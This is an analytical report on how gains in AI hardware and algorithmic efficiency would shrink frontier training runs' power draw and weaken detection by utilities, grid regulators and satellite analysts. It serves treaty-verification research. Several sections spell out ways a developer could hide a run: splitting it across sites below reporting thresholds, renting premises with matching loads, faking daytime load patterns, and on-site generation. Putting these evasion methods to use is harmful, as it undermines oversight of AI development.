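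The central estimate of a 207-fold gain over the H100 has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, these figures imply that silicon has about a 97% chance of allowing a tenfold gain, 67% a hundredfold gain and 16% a thousandfold gain. If efficiency improves 40% a year, chips would reach the central estimate around 2038. EPRI also expects no binding limit for at least another decade.

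The 207-fold figure assumes that both chips use 16-bit arithmetic. If a developer could train entirely in 8-bit on the ideal chip, the same square rule implies about 830 times less energy per operation than an H100 uses in 16-bit. Training entirely in 4-bit would use about 3,300 times less. A thousandfold gain therefore depends on the number format as well as the chip. Researchers have proposed methods for 4-bit training.

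However, the calculation covers only the wires close to the arithmetic. Ho and colleagues list the energy of reading one bit from main memory in a modern chip as about 5 pJ, against about 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit operation. Fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80 pJ, more than 500 times as much energy as using it once. Chips fetch less often by using each number many times before fetching the next, but memory still takes energy, so a real chip would be less efficient than the ideal one.

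The estimate also covers only digital chips that keep memory and arithmetic separate and lose the energy stored in their circuits as heat at every switch. A reversible chip would recover and reuse most of that energy. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible, analog and optical chips, as well as chips that calculate inside the memory, so claims of gains above 207-fold for such hardware would not contradict their estimate.

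### Claims for new kinds of hardware

Companies often announce large efficiency multipliers even for ordinary chips. Nvidia said the B200 was 25 times more efficient than the H100 at certain inference tasks (running a finished model). For training, EPRI instead compares the chips' peak performance, which gives the 62% figure above.

Most claims of efficiency gains of 100 times or more concern experimental designs. One is analog in-memory computing, in which the memory cells themselves multiply numbers. Each cell stores a number as its electrical conductance, the circuit applies a second number as a voltage, and the resulting current is the product of the two. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, so the chip multiplies and sums without moving the stored numbers.

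A team at Peking University published a prominent example in 2025, *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*. Their benchmark suggested 100 times the energy efficiency and 1,000 times the throughput of leading digital processors at solving systems of equations, which the team applied to separating signals in radio systems with many antennas. In the experiments, the chips inverted 16-by-16 matrices. The work involved no neural network, and training a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices with thousands of rows.

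In *Equivalent-accuracy accelerated neural-network training using analogue memory* (2018), Ambrogio, Narayanan, Tsai and colleagues at IBM trained small image-recognition networks with up to 204,900 adjustable connections, using real memory cells for part of the system and software for the rest. Accuracy matched that of ordinary training. Llama 3.1-405B has about two million times as many parameters. The researchers calculated, rather than measured, an efficiency of about 28 trillion operations per second per watt, roughly a hundred times that of the graphics processors of the day. The H100 has since reached 1.4 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, so the same design would now be about 20 times better, before adjusting for its less precise operations. A new technology that takes ten years to reach the market loses much of its lead because ordinary chips improve in the meantime.

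The largest of these figures comes from optical computing, which calculates by passing light through patterned surfaces. Chen, Nazhamaiti, Xu and colleagues (2023) reported in *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* that their chip was more than a thousand times as energy-efficient as leading processors. The chip classified simple images and short videos using networks already trained on conventional computers, so the comparison leaves out training.

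None of these experiments shows that anyone could train a large language model with a hundredth of the energy. Training needs more from the hardware than inference does, because the machine has to update its stored numbers repeatedly in small, accurate steps. Analog memory cells drift and vary from one to the next, so the IBM team combined two types of storage and corrected for the differences between cells.

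According to figures from Ho and colleagues, arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of an H100's energy use (0.15 of 0.7 pJ per FLOP), so more efficient arithmetic alone would save little. In-memory designs are more promising because they aim to reduce the energy spent moving data.

### Training compute grows faster

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval four- to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase since 2020 is about 10,000-fold. EPRI uses a slightly lower rate, 4.2-fold a year since 2018.

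If hardware became 10 times more efficient overnight and training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would draw as much power as before after 1.4 years. Growth in compute would offset a hundredfold gain in 2.9 years and a thousandfold gain in 4.3 years. At EPRI's rate, these periods would be 1.6, 3.2 and 4.8 years. Efficiency actually improves 1.4-fold a year, which offsets only about a fifth of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale, so power has risen throughout.

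Compute has grown faster than power partly because training runs have become longer, which spreads the same energy over more days. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to training time. Runs now last around 100 days, so there is less room to lengthen them. Compute growth could therefore slow after 2027, or developers could add chips even faster to compensate.

Hardware supply already grows more slowly than fivefold a year. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year, and the capacity of the largest site rises about 3.3-fold. If the growth of frontier training runs also slowed to 3.3-fold a year, it would offset a tenfold efficiency gain in 1.9 years and a thousandfold gain in 5.8 years. Grok 4 has long had the most training compute on public record, which may also be a sign of a slowdown, but this is weak evidence because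 the leading laboratories keep their figures secret.

### The forecast for 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI expect the largest single training runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 GW at peak. That is the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of their forecast. The formula behind it is short:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

If compute grows 4-fold a year, run length 1.26-fold and efficiency 1.4-fold, as they have historically, power grows about 2.3-fold a year. For the forecast, the researchers assumed that run length would grow only 10% to 20% a year, because companies want quick results, and that efficiency would improve 33% to 52% a year. Epoch AI reports that power would then grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. Calculated from those rates, a 150 MW load would reach 4 GW in a little over four years at the lower rate and 16 GW in about four and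 a half years at the higher one.

At those rates, a 150 MW run would grow to between 330 and 435 MW after one year, in 2026. The outside estimate for a 2026 model works out to a peak of about 360 to 450 MW, so the forecast is plausible so far, though the comparison depends on a guess about how many chips one developer used.

The forecast already assumes that efficiency will improve by 33% to 52% a year, which compounds to a 4- to 8-fold gain from 2025 to 2030. Applying a multiplier to the forecast therefore means hardware that exceeds the forecast efficiency by that factor. If the multiplier is instead measured from 2025 hardware, the forecast already includes part of it, so the power needed is higher. The last column of the table corrects for this, pairing the low end of the forecast with the faster efficiency growth and the high end with the slower. The reductions are calculated arithmetically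 and apply to the whole facility.

| Efficiency multiplier | Peak power in 2030 if the gain comes on top of the trend | Peak power in 2030 if the gain counts from 2025 hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–16 GW | 32–67 GW |
| 10 | 400 MW–1.6 GW | 3.2–6.7 GW |
| 100 | 40–160 MW | 320–670 MW |
| 1,000 | 4–16 MW | 32–67 MW |

With a hundredfold efficiency gain beyond the trend, the largest training run of 2030 would draw at most about as much power as Grok 4's did. With a thousandfold gain, it would still draw several megawatts, far more than the reference run's 175 kW peak with the same gain, because it would do so much more computing.

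The formula treats its three terms as independent, but EPRI warns that they may not be. If power limits developers, a breakthrough in efficiency would let them train bigger models with the same supply, and the power draw might hardly fall. The figures in the table are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. But scaling up compute takes time even when power is available, because developers also need more training data and have to run preliminary experiments at the larger size.

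Limited supply could also keep power use below the forecast. Neither EPRI nor Epoch AI modelled in detail whether anyone can deliver 16 GW by 2030. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), so a 10 GW run would probably have to span several data centres. Money is another constraint, since EPRI expects individual clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if compute keeps growing fourfold a year. It considers a slowdown almost certain by the 2030s.

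Companies' plans fit the lower part of the range better than the upper. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its total data-centre capacity to rise from 1.9 GW in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. However, OpenAI also needs that capacity to serve users and run experiments.

### The same capability for less power

A developer who wanted only to match Grok 4 would need less compute every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation through better model designs, data and training settings. EPRI cites a 2024 paper by Ho and others, which estimates that this algorithmic progress has been about threefold a year for language models over the past decade. At that rate, a similar result takes about a third as much compute each year as it did the year before.

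Algorithmic progress reduces the power of the whole site, not only the chips, because a run with a third of the operations needs a third of the servers. It also requires no new hardware. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the reference run's 130 MW would fall a thousandfold in 6.3 years on today's chips. If better chips add 1.4-fold a year and the rest of the equipment keeps pace, the combined gain is 4.2-fold a year, and the same reduction takes just under five years. At that rate, a developer could train the equivalent of Grok 4 in 2030 on roughly 130 kW.

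DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, matched or beat Meta's five-month-older Llama 3.1-405B on standard tests. According to EPRI, training V3 took about 10% as much compute as training Llama and drew about 3 MW. A tenfold drop in compute in five months is much faster than the trend, but one pair of models is weak evidence, since Meta may have trained less efficiently than it could have.

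Estimates of the general rate differ enormously. One critic calculates that the paper's own central figure, a doubling of efficiency every eight or nine months, is nearer 2.5-fold a year than threefold. The same critic puts the real gain since GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, at only about fivefold for models of the standard design, and suggests about 30% a year as the better long-run rate. At the other extreme, one analysis argues for as much as 60-fold a year. It looks at catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute later developers need to match a level that someone else has already reached. Combined with chips that improve 1.4-fold a year, the estimates give these waiting times (arithmetic):

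| Algorithmic progress per year | Combined with chips | 10× less power | 100× less power | 1,000× less power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.8× | 3.8 years | 7.7 years | 11.5 years |
| 2.5× | 3.5× | 1.8 years | 3.7 years | 5.5 years |
| 3× | 4.2× | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 60× | 84× | 6 months | 1 year | 1.6 years |

The top estimate can't hold for long. Three years of 84-fold annual gains would cut the reference run's power to about 220 watts, less than a third of what a single H100 draws. The sixtyfold figure may describe a short period in which developers copied a few large advances.

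The critic objects that the 2024 paper compares old and new models unfairly. A good comparison would train each design at several sizes, with the best settings for each, and measure how much compute each needs to reach the same score. Published models rarely come with such tests. If an older model had poor settings, correcting them looks like a new discovery, and the measured rate of progress comes out too high. Supporters of a broad definition reply that finding the right settings is also progress, since a developer who knows them needs less compute.

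Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, complicate the comparison further. A developer can now reach a given test score with a smaller training run by letting the model compute longer on each question. The training site then uses less power, but the data centres that serve the model use more electricity, which offsets part of the saving. According to Epoch AI, the price of using a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, so the result depends heavily on which test defines "the same capability".

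## What utilities and regulators notice

An electricity company meters every customer, so a training run that buys power from the grid always leaves a record. That record may not show that the customer is training an AI model. A load is visible if it is large enough for a given observer to notice, and identifiable if the observer can also tell it apart from other loads, such as a factory or an ordinary data centre.

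On hardware 100 times more efficient, the reference run would average 1.3 MW. A good commercial meter is accurate to about half a percent, so the utility would know this load to within 6.5 kW, roughly what nine H100s draw. But a frozen-food warehouse that also averaged 1.3 MW, running day and night, would use the same 950 MWh or so a month and get nearly the same bill. Even with accurate readings for both buildings, the utility couldn't tell from them which one holds the chips.

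The regular dips in a training run's power draw could reveal it, but they last only seconds, and utility meters usually store averages over 15 minutes or an hour. To see the dips, someone would have to install a faster recorder on the customer's connection, and would probably do so only if they already suspected the site.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well various detection methods work as AI facilities shrink. They describe a computing site's electrical load as high and flat, with little difference between day and night. Most commercial buildings don't have this kind of load, but cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and many factories do. They conclude that even at 10 MW, the size of a load doesn't identify it as AI.

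Knowing that a building is a data centre doesn't tell an inspector how much training happens there. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest converting the energy delivered to a data centre into an approximate number of FLOP, though they warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. The inspector also needs to know how much energy the hardware uses per operation. If the inspector assumed today's 2.2 pJ at a site that was really 100 times more efficient, they would calculate 5×10^24 FLOP from 3.1 GWh, when the true figure was 5×10^26. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed treaties that would ban training above limits of between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Under a limit of 10^25, the inspector would clear a run that used 50 times the permitted amount.

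### The connection a site needs

A utility learns most about a customer when the customer asks for a new connection, and how much it asks depends on the size. For the three-phase supply that large customers use, the relation is:

power = 1.73 × voltage × current × power factor

Modern servers have a power factor of about 0.95. Many American utilities distribute power locally at about 12.5 kV, on lines that carry up to roughly 600 amperes, so one line can deliver about 12 MW. The table shows the current each version of the reference run would draw and the connection it would typically need. The currents are calculated, but the connections vary between utilities.

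| Peak load of the reference run | Current at 12.5 kV | Likely connection | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 MW (today) | 8,500 A | High-voltage transmission line and the site's own substation | Local utility, owner of the transmission lines, regional grid operator |
| 17.5 MW (10×) | 850 A | Own substation, or two dedicated local lines | Local utility's planners |
| 1.75 MW (100×) | 85 A | Own transformer on an ordinary local line | The engineer who approves the transformer |
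| 175 kW (1,000×) | 8.5 A | An ordinary transformer, possibly a shared one | The billing department |

At 175 MW, the site would need about 14 local lines, so the utility connects it to the transmission grid instead, where a single 138 kV circuit can carry the load at about 770 amperes. Before agreeing, engineers simulate how the rest of the network would respond if a power line or generator failed while the site was drawing full power. For this they need to know how the customer's equipment behaves, so they ask the customer. At this size, the utility learns the site's purpose from the application, long before it supplies any power.

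A 17.5 MW customer goes through a similar process on a smaller scale. It would use half or more of a typical local substation's capacity, so planners check whether the transformers have room, and the customer usually signs a contract to pay for new equipment. A utility that distributes at 34.5 kV could serve the site from one line. The regional grid operator might never learn about the individual customer, because it sees the load as part of a substation's total.

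Around 1 MW, the utility mostly needs to know how big a transformer to install. Around 100 kW, a standard form is often enough. A developer can avoid the form by moving into a building that already has a large enough supply, such as a closed supermarket, and putting the account in its own name. A typical American house would not work, because its 200-ampere, 240-volt connection can deliver only 48 kW.

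Somewhat larger runs also go unnoticed if they use rented space in an existing data centre. The utility's customer is then the landlord, who contracted for the building's full power capacity years ago, so a new tenant's servers only bring the draw closer to what the utility already expected.

### Who has to apply

US rules for connecting large users to the grid changed in 2026. In October 2025, the Energy Department proposed that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, standardise these connections. Clean Power Press (2026) gives the threshold in that proceeding as 20 MW. On 18 June 2026, FERC instead sent separate orders to six regional grid operators and suggested a higher threshold.

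FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from the Atlantic coast to Illinois, sets out that definition. A large load is a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak of 50 MW or more and a connection above 69 kV, that doesn't share its connection with a power station. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) describes all the parallel orders in the same terms. The companies and state bodies whose comments FERC cites wanted thresholds between 20 and 100 MW. None suggested a threshold near 10 MW, because they were worried about blackouts and costs, and a single customer of that size poses no threat of either.

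Under the procedure that FERC outlines, a large customer's supplier would submit data on how the load behaves, pay a non-refundable fee and disclose any similar request for the same customer. Engineers would then have 60 to 90 days to report what new equipment the grid needs. Developers often ask several utilities about one project, so outside observers who rely on lists of applications count many sites that will never be built. PJM's transmission owners also told FERC that many data centres draw far less power at opening than after expansion.

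By 1 December 2026, all six operators had filed draft rules, but according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), the filings don't create a single national rule. New York's operator proposes a 50 MW threshold and counts sites together if they are within two miles and two electrical buses (connection points on the grid) of each other. PJM also proposes a threshold of 50 MW at one location, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). PJM asked for its new transmission services and related changes to take effect on 16 March 2027, but set no date for a faster process that would study new loads and new power stations together.

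In 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which covers new loads of 75 MW or more at a single site. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and disclose whether they have a similar request pending elsewhere in the state.

All of these rules have some force because the customer wants something that requires compliance. A developer who needs 100 MW from the grid has to apply, because the utility will not build the line otherwise. But a developer who falsely described the site as a cloud data centre would pass, since the engineers ask about voltage and reliability, not AI models.

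### Who reports whom

PJM had little direct knowledge of its largest customers before these changes. PJM (2026) explains that it has no queue for new loads and relies on forecasts from the companies that supply them. On 29 September 2026, 12 utilities presented their expected load additions, mostly data centres, to one of its committees. FERC's order raises the concern that without clearer rules PJM will lack the "ongoing visibility" it needs to run the grid reliably.

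A new registry should help utilities and regulators notice large users. In July 2026, PJM announced a list of data centres and other large users whose power it might cut in a shortage (Aton, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, 2026). On 9 October, FERC rejected most of PJM's wider plan, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). It did not reject the registry, which was due to start three days later. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* describes the registry as a database in which utilities must report customers that use large amounts of electricity at one site, such as a data centre or a factory.

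Hidden training runs are easier to find because the utility files the report. A site would be listed even if its operator said nothing, because the utility knows from its billing how much power it sells. PJM's November filing would also record a baseline for each existing large load and require a study of any increase above it. A steelworks that added a 60 MW computing hall would then have to explain the extra demand.

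PJM also has a growing reason to learn which of its loads are computers. Along with the November filing, it proposed special rules on keeping "large computational loads" connected when the voltage briefly drops, citing an incident on 22 July 2026. If many data centres disconnect at once, the grid suddenly has too much power, so a grid operator has to know where they are. This would make large AI sites easier to identify, though mainly at the sizes that are already hardest to hide.

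The European Union sets much lower thresholds than the American ones, but it relies on operators to report their own data centres. Its 2023 energy efficiency directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and other data each year. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as parliament passed it in 2023, applies from 300 kW of connected power. An operator who wanted secrecy could fail to register, and officials would then need some other way of learning that the data centre existed. The directive also exempts data centres used exclusively for defence and civil protection, which is probably where a government would put a secret run.

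Officials could combine the two approaches by asking utilities for a list of every customer above 500 kW and crossing off those that had registered. Someone would then have to check the remaining customers, which would include hospitals, shopping malls, cold stores and perhaps an unregistered data centre.

In early 2024 the US EIA began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners, but dropped it after a mining company and a trade association sued. For Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's national estimate of data centre electricity use, Smith and colleagues multiply the number of servers and chips that manufacturers shipped by the power each type probably draws, without using meter readings. This gives 192 TWh for 2024. The reference run's 310 GWh would be 0.16% of that total, far too little to notice in an estimate made this way.

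### When the reference run drops below the thresholds

The American thresholds apply to the peak draw of the whole site, the EU's to installed computing equipment only, and Germany's to the power of the facility's connection. Allowing for these differences, one can calculate how much more efficient a whole facility has to become before a run falls below each threshold. The larger run, the outside estimate for a leading 2026 model, peaks at about 450 MW.

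| Rule | Threshold | Reference run drops below it at | Larger run drops below it at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | 2.3× | 6× |
| FERC's suggested definition | 50 MW | 3.5× | 9× |
| US Energy Department's proposal of 2025 | 20 MW | 9× | 23× |
| EU reporting duty | 500 kW of computing equipment | 290× | 760× |
| German reporting duty | 300 kW of connected power | 580× | 1,500× |

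With a tenfold gain, the reference run would fall below every American threshold, including the one FERC did not adopt. The larger run would peak at about 45 MW, so it would get an official study under a 20 MW threshold but not under a 50 MW one. The European duties would apply to both runs even after a hundredfold gain.

These multipliers hold only if the site runs nothing else, which is rarely true of a commercial laboratory, and if the whole facility becomes more efficient. If only the chips improved, the reference run would still peak at between 27 and 93 MW, and whether a US rule applied would depend on how much power the other equipment drew.

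A developer can also get under the thresholds with today's hardware. Stretching the reference run to a year lowers its peak to 48 MW, just below FERC's figure. Splitting the run between sites instead lowers the peak at each site even further. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that distributed training could let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out one large run together. The reference run would need 21 such sites, each peaking at about 8.5 MW. Each site's local utility would see its load, but no rule in the United States would require the 21 utilities to share that information. The main obstacle is technical, since chips that exchange data over long distances spend more time waiting for each other.

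Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, and a chip is as easy to trace in a small building as in a large one.

### How many other sites look the same

If a load falls below the reporting thresholds, an investigator has to pick it out from similar ones, which is harder when there are more of them. The most widely used counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite. It estimates with 70% confidence that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. This is probably an undercount, because it misses many Chinese sites and data centres that companies run for themselves. The study estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW.

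The study has no figure for 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten put it between 1,325 and 30,000, but 1,325 is the top of an estimate, so the lower bound should be 335. The range is too wide to be of much practical use.

The count above 10 MW appears to have grown, based on newer figures. The Vanguard USA reports a Harvard-led estimate that 403 hyperscale data centres in the United States alone (the very large kind that cloud companies run) used about 82 TWh in a year. That averages 23 MW per site, close to what the larger run would draw after a fifteenfold efficiency gain.

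Some sites that aren't data centres in the usual sense also draw steady power. The EIA identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and the largest reached 500 MW. A mine is perhaps the best disguise for a training site, because both are halls full of chips running day and night. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses also draw power around the clock.

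Smaller loads are much more common. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a 100 kW load sits among mid-size commercial customers that number in the millions in the United States. That looks too high, because they cite a table of buildings by floor area. The EIA's figures on electricity use show about 210,000 commercial buildings that use more than 1 million kWh a year, which is an average draw of 114 kW, and most of those would not have a flat load. That is still too many for a 100 kW training run to be detected by its power use.

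Suppose, optimistically, that a test always detects a hidden training site from its meter data and wrongly flags only 1% of other customers. Among 1,000 sites above 10 MW, it would wrongly flag about 10, and inspectors could visit them all in a month. Among 210,000 buildings, it would wrongly flag about 2,100. An agency with the legal power to enter could inspect those too, but it would need a reason to start.

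### Small loads in the wrong place

Utilities find loads much smaller than 100 kW when the load is unusual for the address. An average American household draws about 1.2 kW, so ten cryptocurrency-mining machines of 3 kW each, running in a garage, would draw as much as 25 households. A utility with smart meters can find them with a simple search for homes whose consumption has jumped.

Many illegal cryptocurrency miners bypass the meter to avoid paying. The utility can catch them by putting another meter on the neighbourhood's transformer and comparing its reading with the total its customers are billed for. If the transformer delivers 80 kW more than the customers pay for, someone on that street is stealing. Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found nearly 14,000 premises that were stealing power for mining between 2020 and August 2025.

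People can notice an electrical load without knowing what it is for. In May 2021, West Midlands Police raided an industrial unit in Sandwell, near Birmingham, expecting to find a cannabis farm. There had been reports of visitors at odd hours, thick wiring and ventilation ducts were visible, and a police drone had detected a lot of heat. Inside, officers found about 100 cryptocurrency mining computers running on an illegal electricity connection. At 1.5 to 3 kW per machine, they would have drawn 150 to 300 kW, about as much as the reference run would need if hardware became 1,000 times more efficient.

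Inspectors probably can't take much comfort from these cases. Miners get caught because they steal electricity or choose cheap premises where such a large load is unusual. A developer with a valuable model to train would pay the bill and rent a former supermarket or cold store, where 130 kW is normal. The power supplied through the transformer would then match the metered use, and a search for sudden jumps would find nothing, since the previous tenant used just as much.

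The timing of electricity use would still be a clue. A shop uses less electricity at night and more in summer, while a computing hall's use barely changes. An analyst who compared the new tenant's hourly readings with the old tenant's might well notice the difference. The tenant could switch on heaters during the day to imitate a shop, which would not cost very much at 130 kW.

### Sites that make their own power

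All of this assumes that the site buys electricity from a utility. If it generates its own, the utility learns less about the site, or nothing.

A data centre can stay on the grid and run generators behind its meter, which then records only the site's consumption minus its own generation. A site that uses 60 MW and generates 50 MW looks like a 10 MW customer. PJM's November filing would let a retail customer subtract at most 50 MW of on-site generation from its grid use, according to Holland & Knight, with exemptions for older contracts and for plants that also supply heat. At today's efficiency, the reference run would still show up as at least 125 MW at its peak. After a tenfold gain, its 17.5 MW would fit under the cap. The local utility would normally know about the generators, because running them alongside the grid requires its agreement, but it could no longer read the site's total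 consumption from the meter.

Wasil and colleagues mention that a data centre could be hidden inside a power station. Power stations use several percent of their own output to run pumps, fans and other equipment. At a 1,000 MW plant that might be 50 MW, and a data centre's additional 13 MW could be mistaken for the higher consumption of a less efficient plant.

A utility has nothing to measure at a site with no grid connection. Such sites used to be unusual enough to attract attention, but they are becoming less so. Mondaq's *"Large Loads"—Meaning Data Centers—Won't Wait* (2026) describes developers turning to off-grid projects because they can't wait for a connection. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own generation will make such sites look normal.

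A site that generates its own power needs fuel instead of a grid connection. Diesel holds about 10 kWh per litre, and a generator turns roughly 35% of that into electricity. At 13 MW, the site would burn about 89,000 litres a day, or three 30,000-litre tankers. In practice it would need a gas pipeline, and the pipeline company would know about the site. One tanker would last a little over three days at 1.3 MW and almost five weeks at 130 kW.

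## What intelligence services notice

An intelligence service watching another country usually can't get meter readings or connection files from the utility, so it has to rely on what it can observe from outside the site. The most useful signs of a computing site are its heat and, above all, its cooling equipment. Analysts can measure that equipment well at sites of 100 MW or more, and the best public evidence suggests that they can still pick out sites of about 10 MW. Somewhere below that, a training site starts to look like any other air-conditioned building.

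### From electricity to heat

Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat on site. Chips don't store energy in a product, as an aluminium smelter does in its metal. Current charges tiny wires and switches transistors, and when the charge drains away, the energy becomes heat in the silicon. A run that draws 130 MW therefore releases about 130 MW of heat, and hardware that does the same run on a tenth of the electricity releases a tenth of the heat.

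If fans remove that heat by blowing outdoor air past warm pipes, and the air leaves 10 °C warmer, each cubic metre carries off about 12 kilojoules. By that arithmetic, the fans have to move roughly 11,000 cubic metres of air a second at 130 MW, enough to fill more than four Olympic swimming pools. They have to move 110 cubic metres a second at 1.3 MW and only 11 at 130 kW. Large sites therefore keep their cooling equipment outdoors, beside the building or on its roof, where a satellite can photograph it.

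Two kinds of equipment do most of the cooling. An air-cooled chiller is a long box that moves heat into a refrigerant and blows air over the coils, usually with many small fans on top. In a cooling tower, warm water trickles down while a fan draws air up through it. Some of the water evaporates and carries away heat, so a tower needs only a few very large fans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes towers as rectangular blocks with a row of big round openings that show clearly in high-resolution images. A chiller's fans are distinct only in images with pixels of about 30 cm or less.

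Factories and offices have cooling equipment too, so Epoch AI looks for it together with rows of backup diesel generators along the building and an electrical substation nearby. The Federation of American Scientists says a huge building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

### Estimating power from fans

Epoch AI also uses the cooling equipment to estimate how much power a site draws. Its researchers identify the type of unit, count the units, and note how many fans each has and how wide they are. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts those features into the heat that one unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

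power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = power of computing equipment × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units also remove. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

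One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. At the industry's usual conversion of about 4.4 kW for every 3 gallons a minute, that is 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's figure. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site's computing equipment at 237 MW.

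Each of those fans removes about 15 MW of heat. At today's efficiency, the reference run peaks at 175 MW and would need about twelve. After a tenfold gain it would need just over one, and after a hundredfold gain about a tenth of one fan's capacity.

Omaha is a favourable case. A cooling unit's specifications alone allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, because the heat it removes depends on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI reports that its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. Elsewhere it could only compare them with other estimates, such as those based on the number of chips, and its model gave 77% to 118% of those values. Epoch expects 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4, so a true 130 MW would usually be estimated at between about 93 and 182 MW. Estimates for new sites may be somewhat less accurate,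 since Epoch tuned the model on the same reference values after an earlier version had larger errors.

Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes bigger errors. When Epoch applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because the units were air-cooled condensers. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

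For these reasons Epoch prefers several sources per site. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates, each based on the cooling equipment, the number of chips or direct reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch chose 147 MW.

### Finding a site nobody has announced

Epoch usually starts from a tip, such as a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or an entry in someone else's database. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land, with buildings they recognised from an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio, they found one of Amazon's and one of Microsoft's.

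Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 large American sites with about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 45%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. Most of the remainder is probably not secret, because Epoch gives priority to the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and acknowledges a gap in its coverage of data centres below 100 MW, which could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity.

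Searching for data centres without tips about where to look would be expensive for a nonprofit. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest price, photographing all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost about $140 million. A large intelligence agency could afford that, and some have their own satellites. It would then have to recognise data centres among millions of other buildings, and the Federation doubts that visible-light images are good enough for this. It warns that even very large data centres may look too generic to identify unless the analyst already knows where they are.

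### Colossus and Ajman

A Federation study tested what can be learned from ordinary satellite photographs of two known sites. Its author had worked on Epoch's project, so the study is not a fully independent check on Epoch's methods. It concentrates on data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may sit inside existing buildings without distinctive features.

The first site is in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna is building a 100 MW data centre with 20 halls of 5 MW each. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free satellite image from the previous day, with pixels 10 metres wide, already showed the outline of the site and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing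 completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the opening date for the first phase.

This is encouraging for anyone checking a treaty, because construction takes many months and changes a large area of land. Even cheap images can show whether a government or company is telling the truth about a 100 MW site. Images are much less informative once the building is finished, when cars in the car park show that people are at work but not what the computers are doing.

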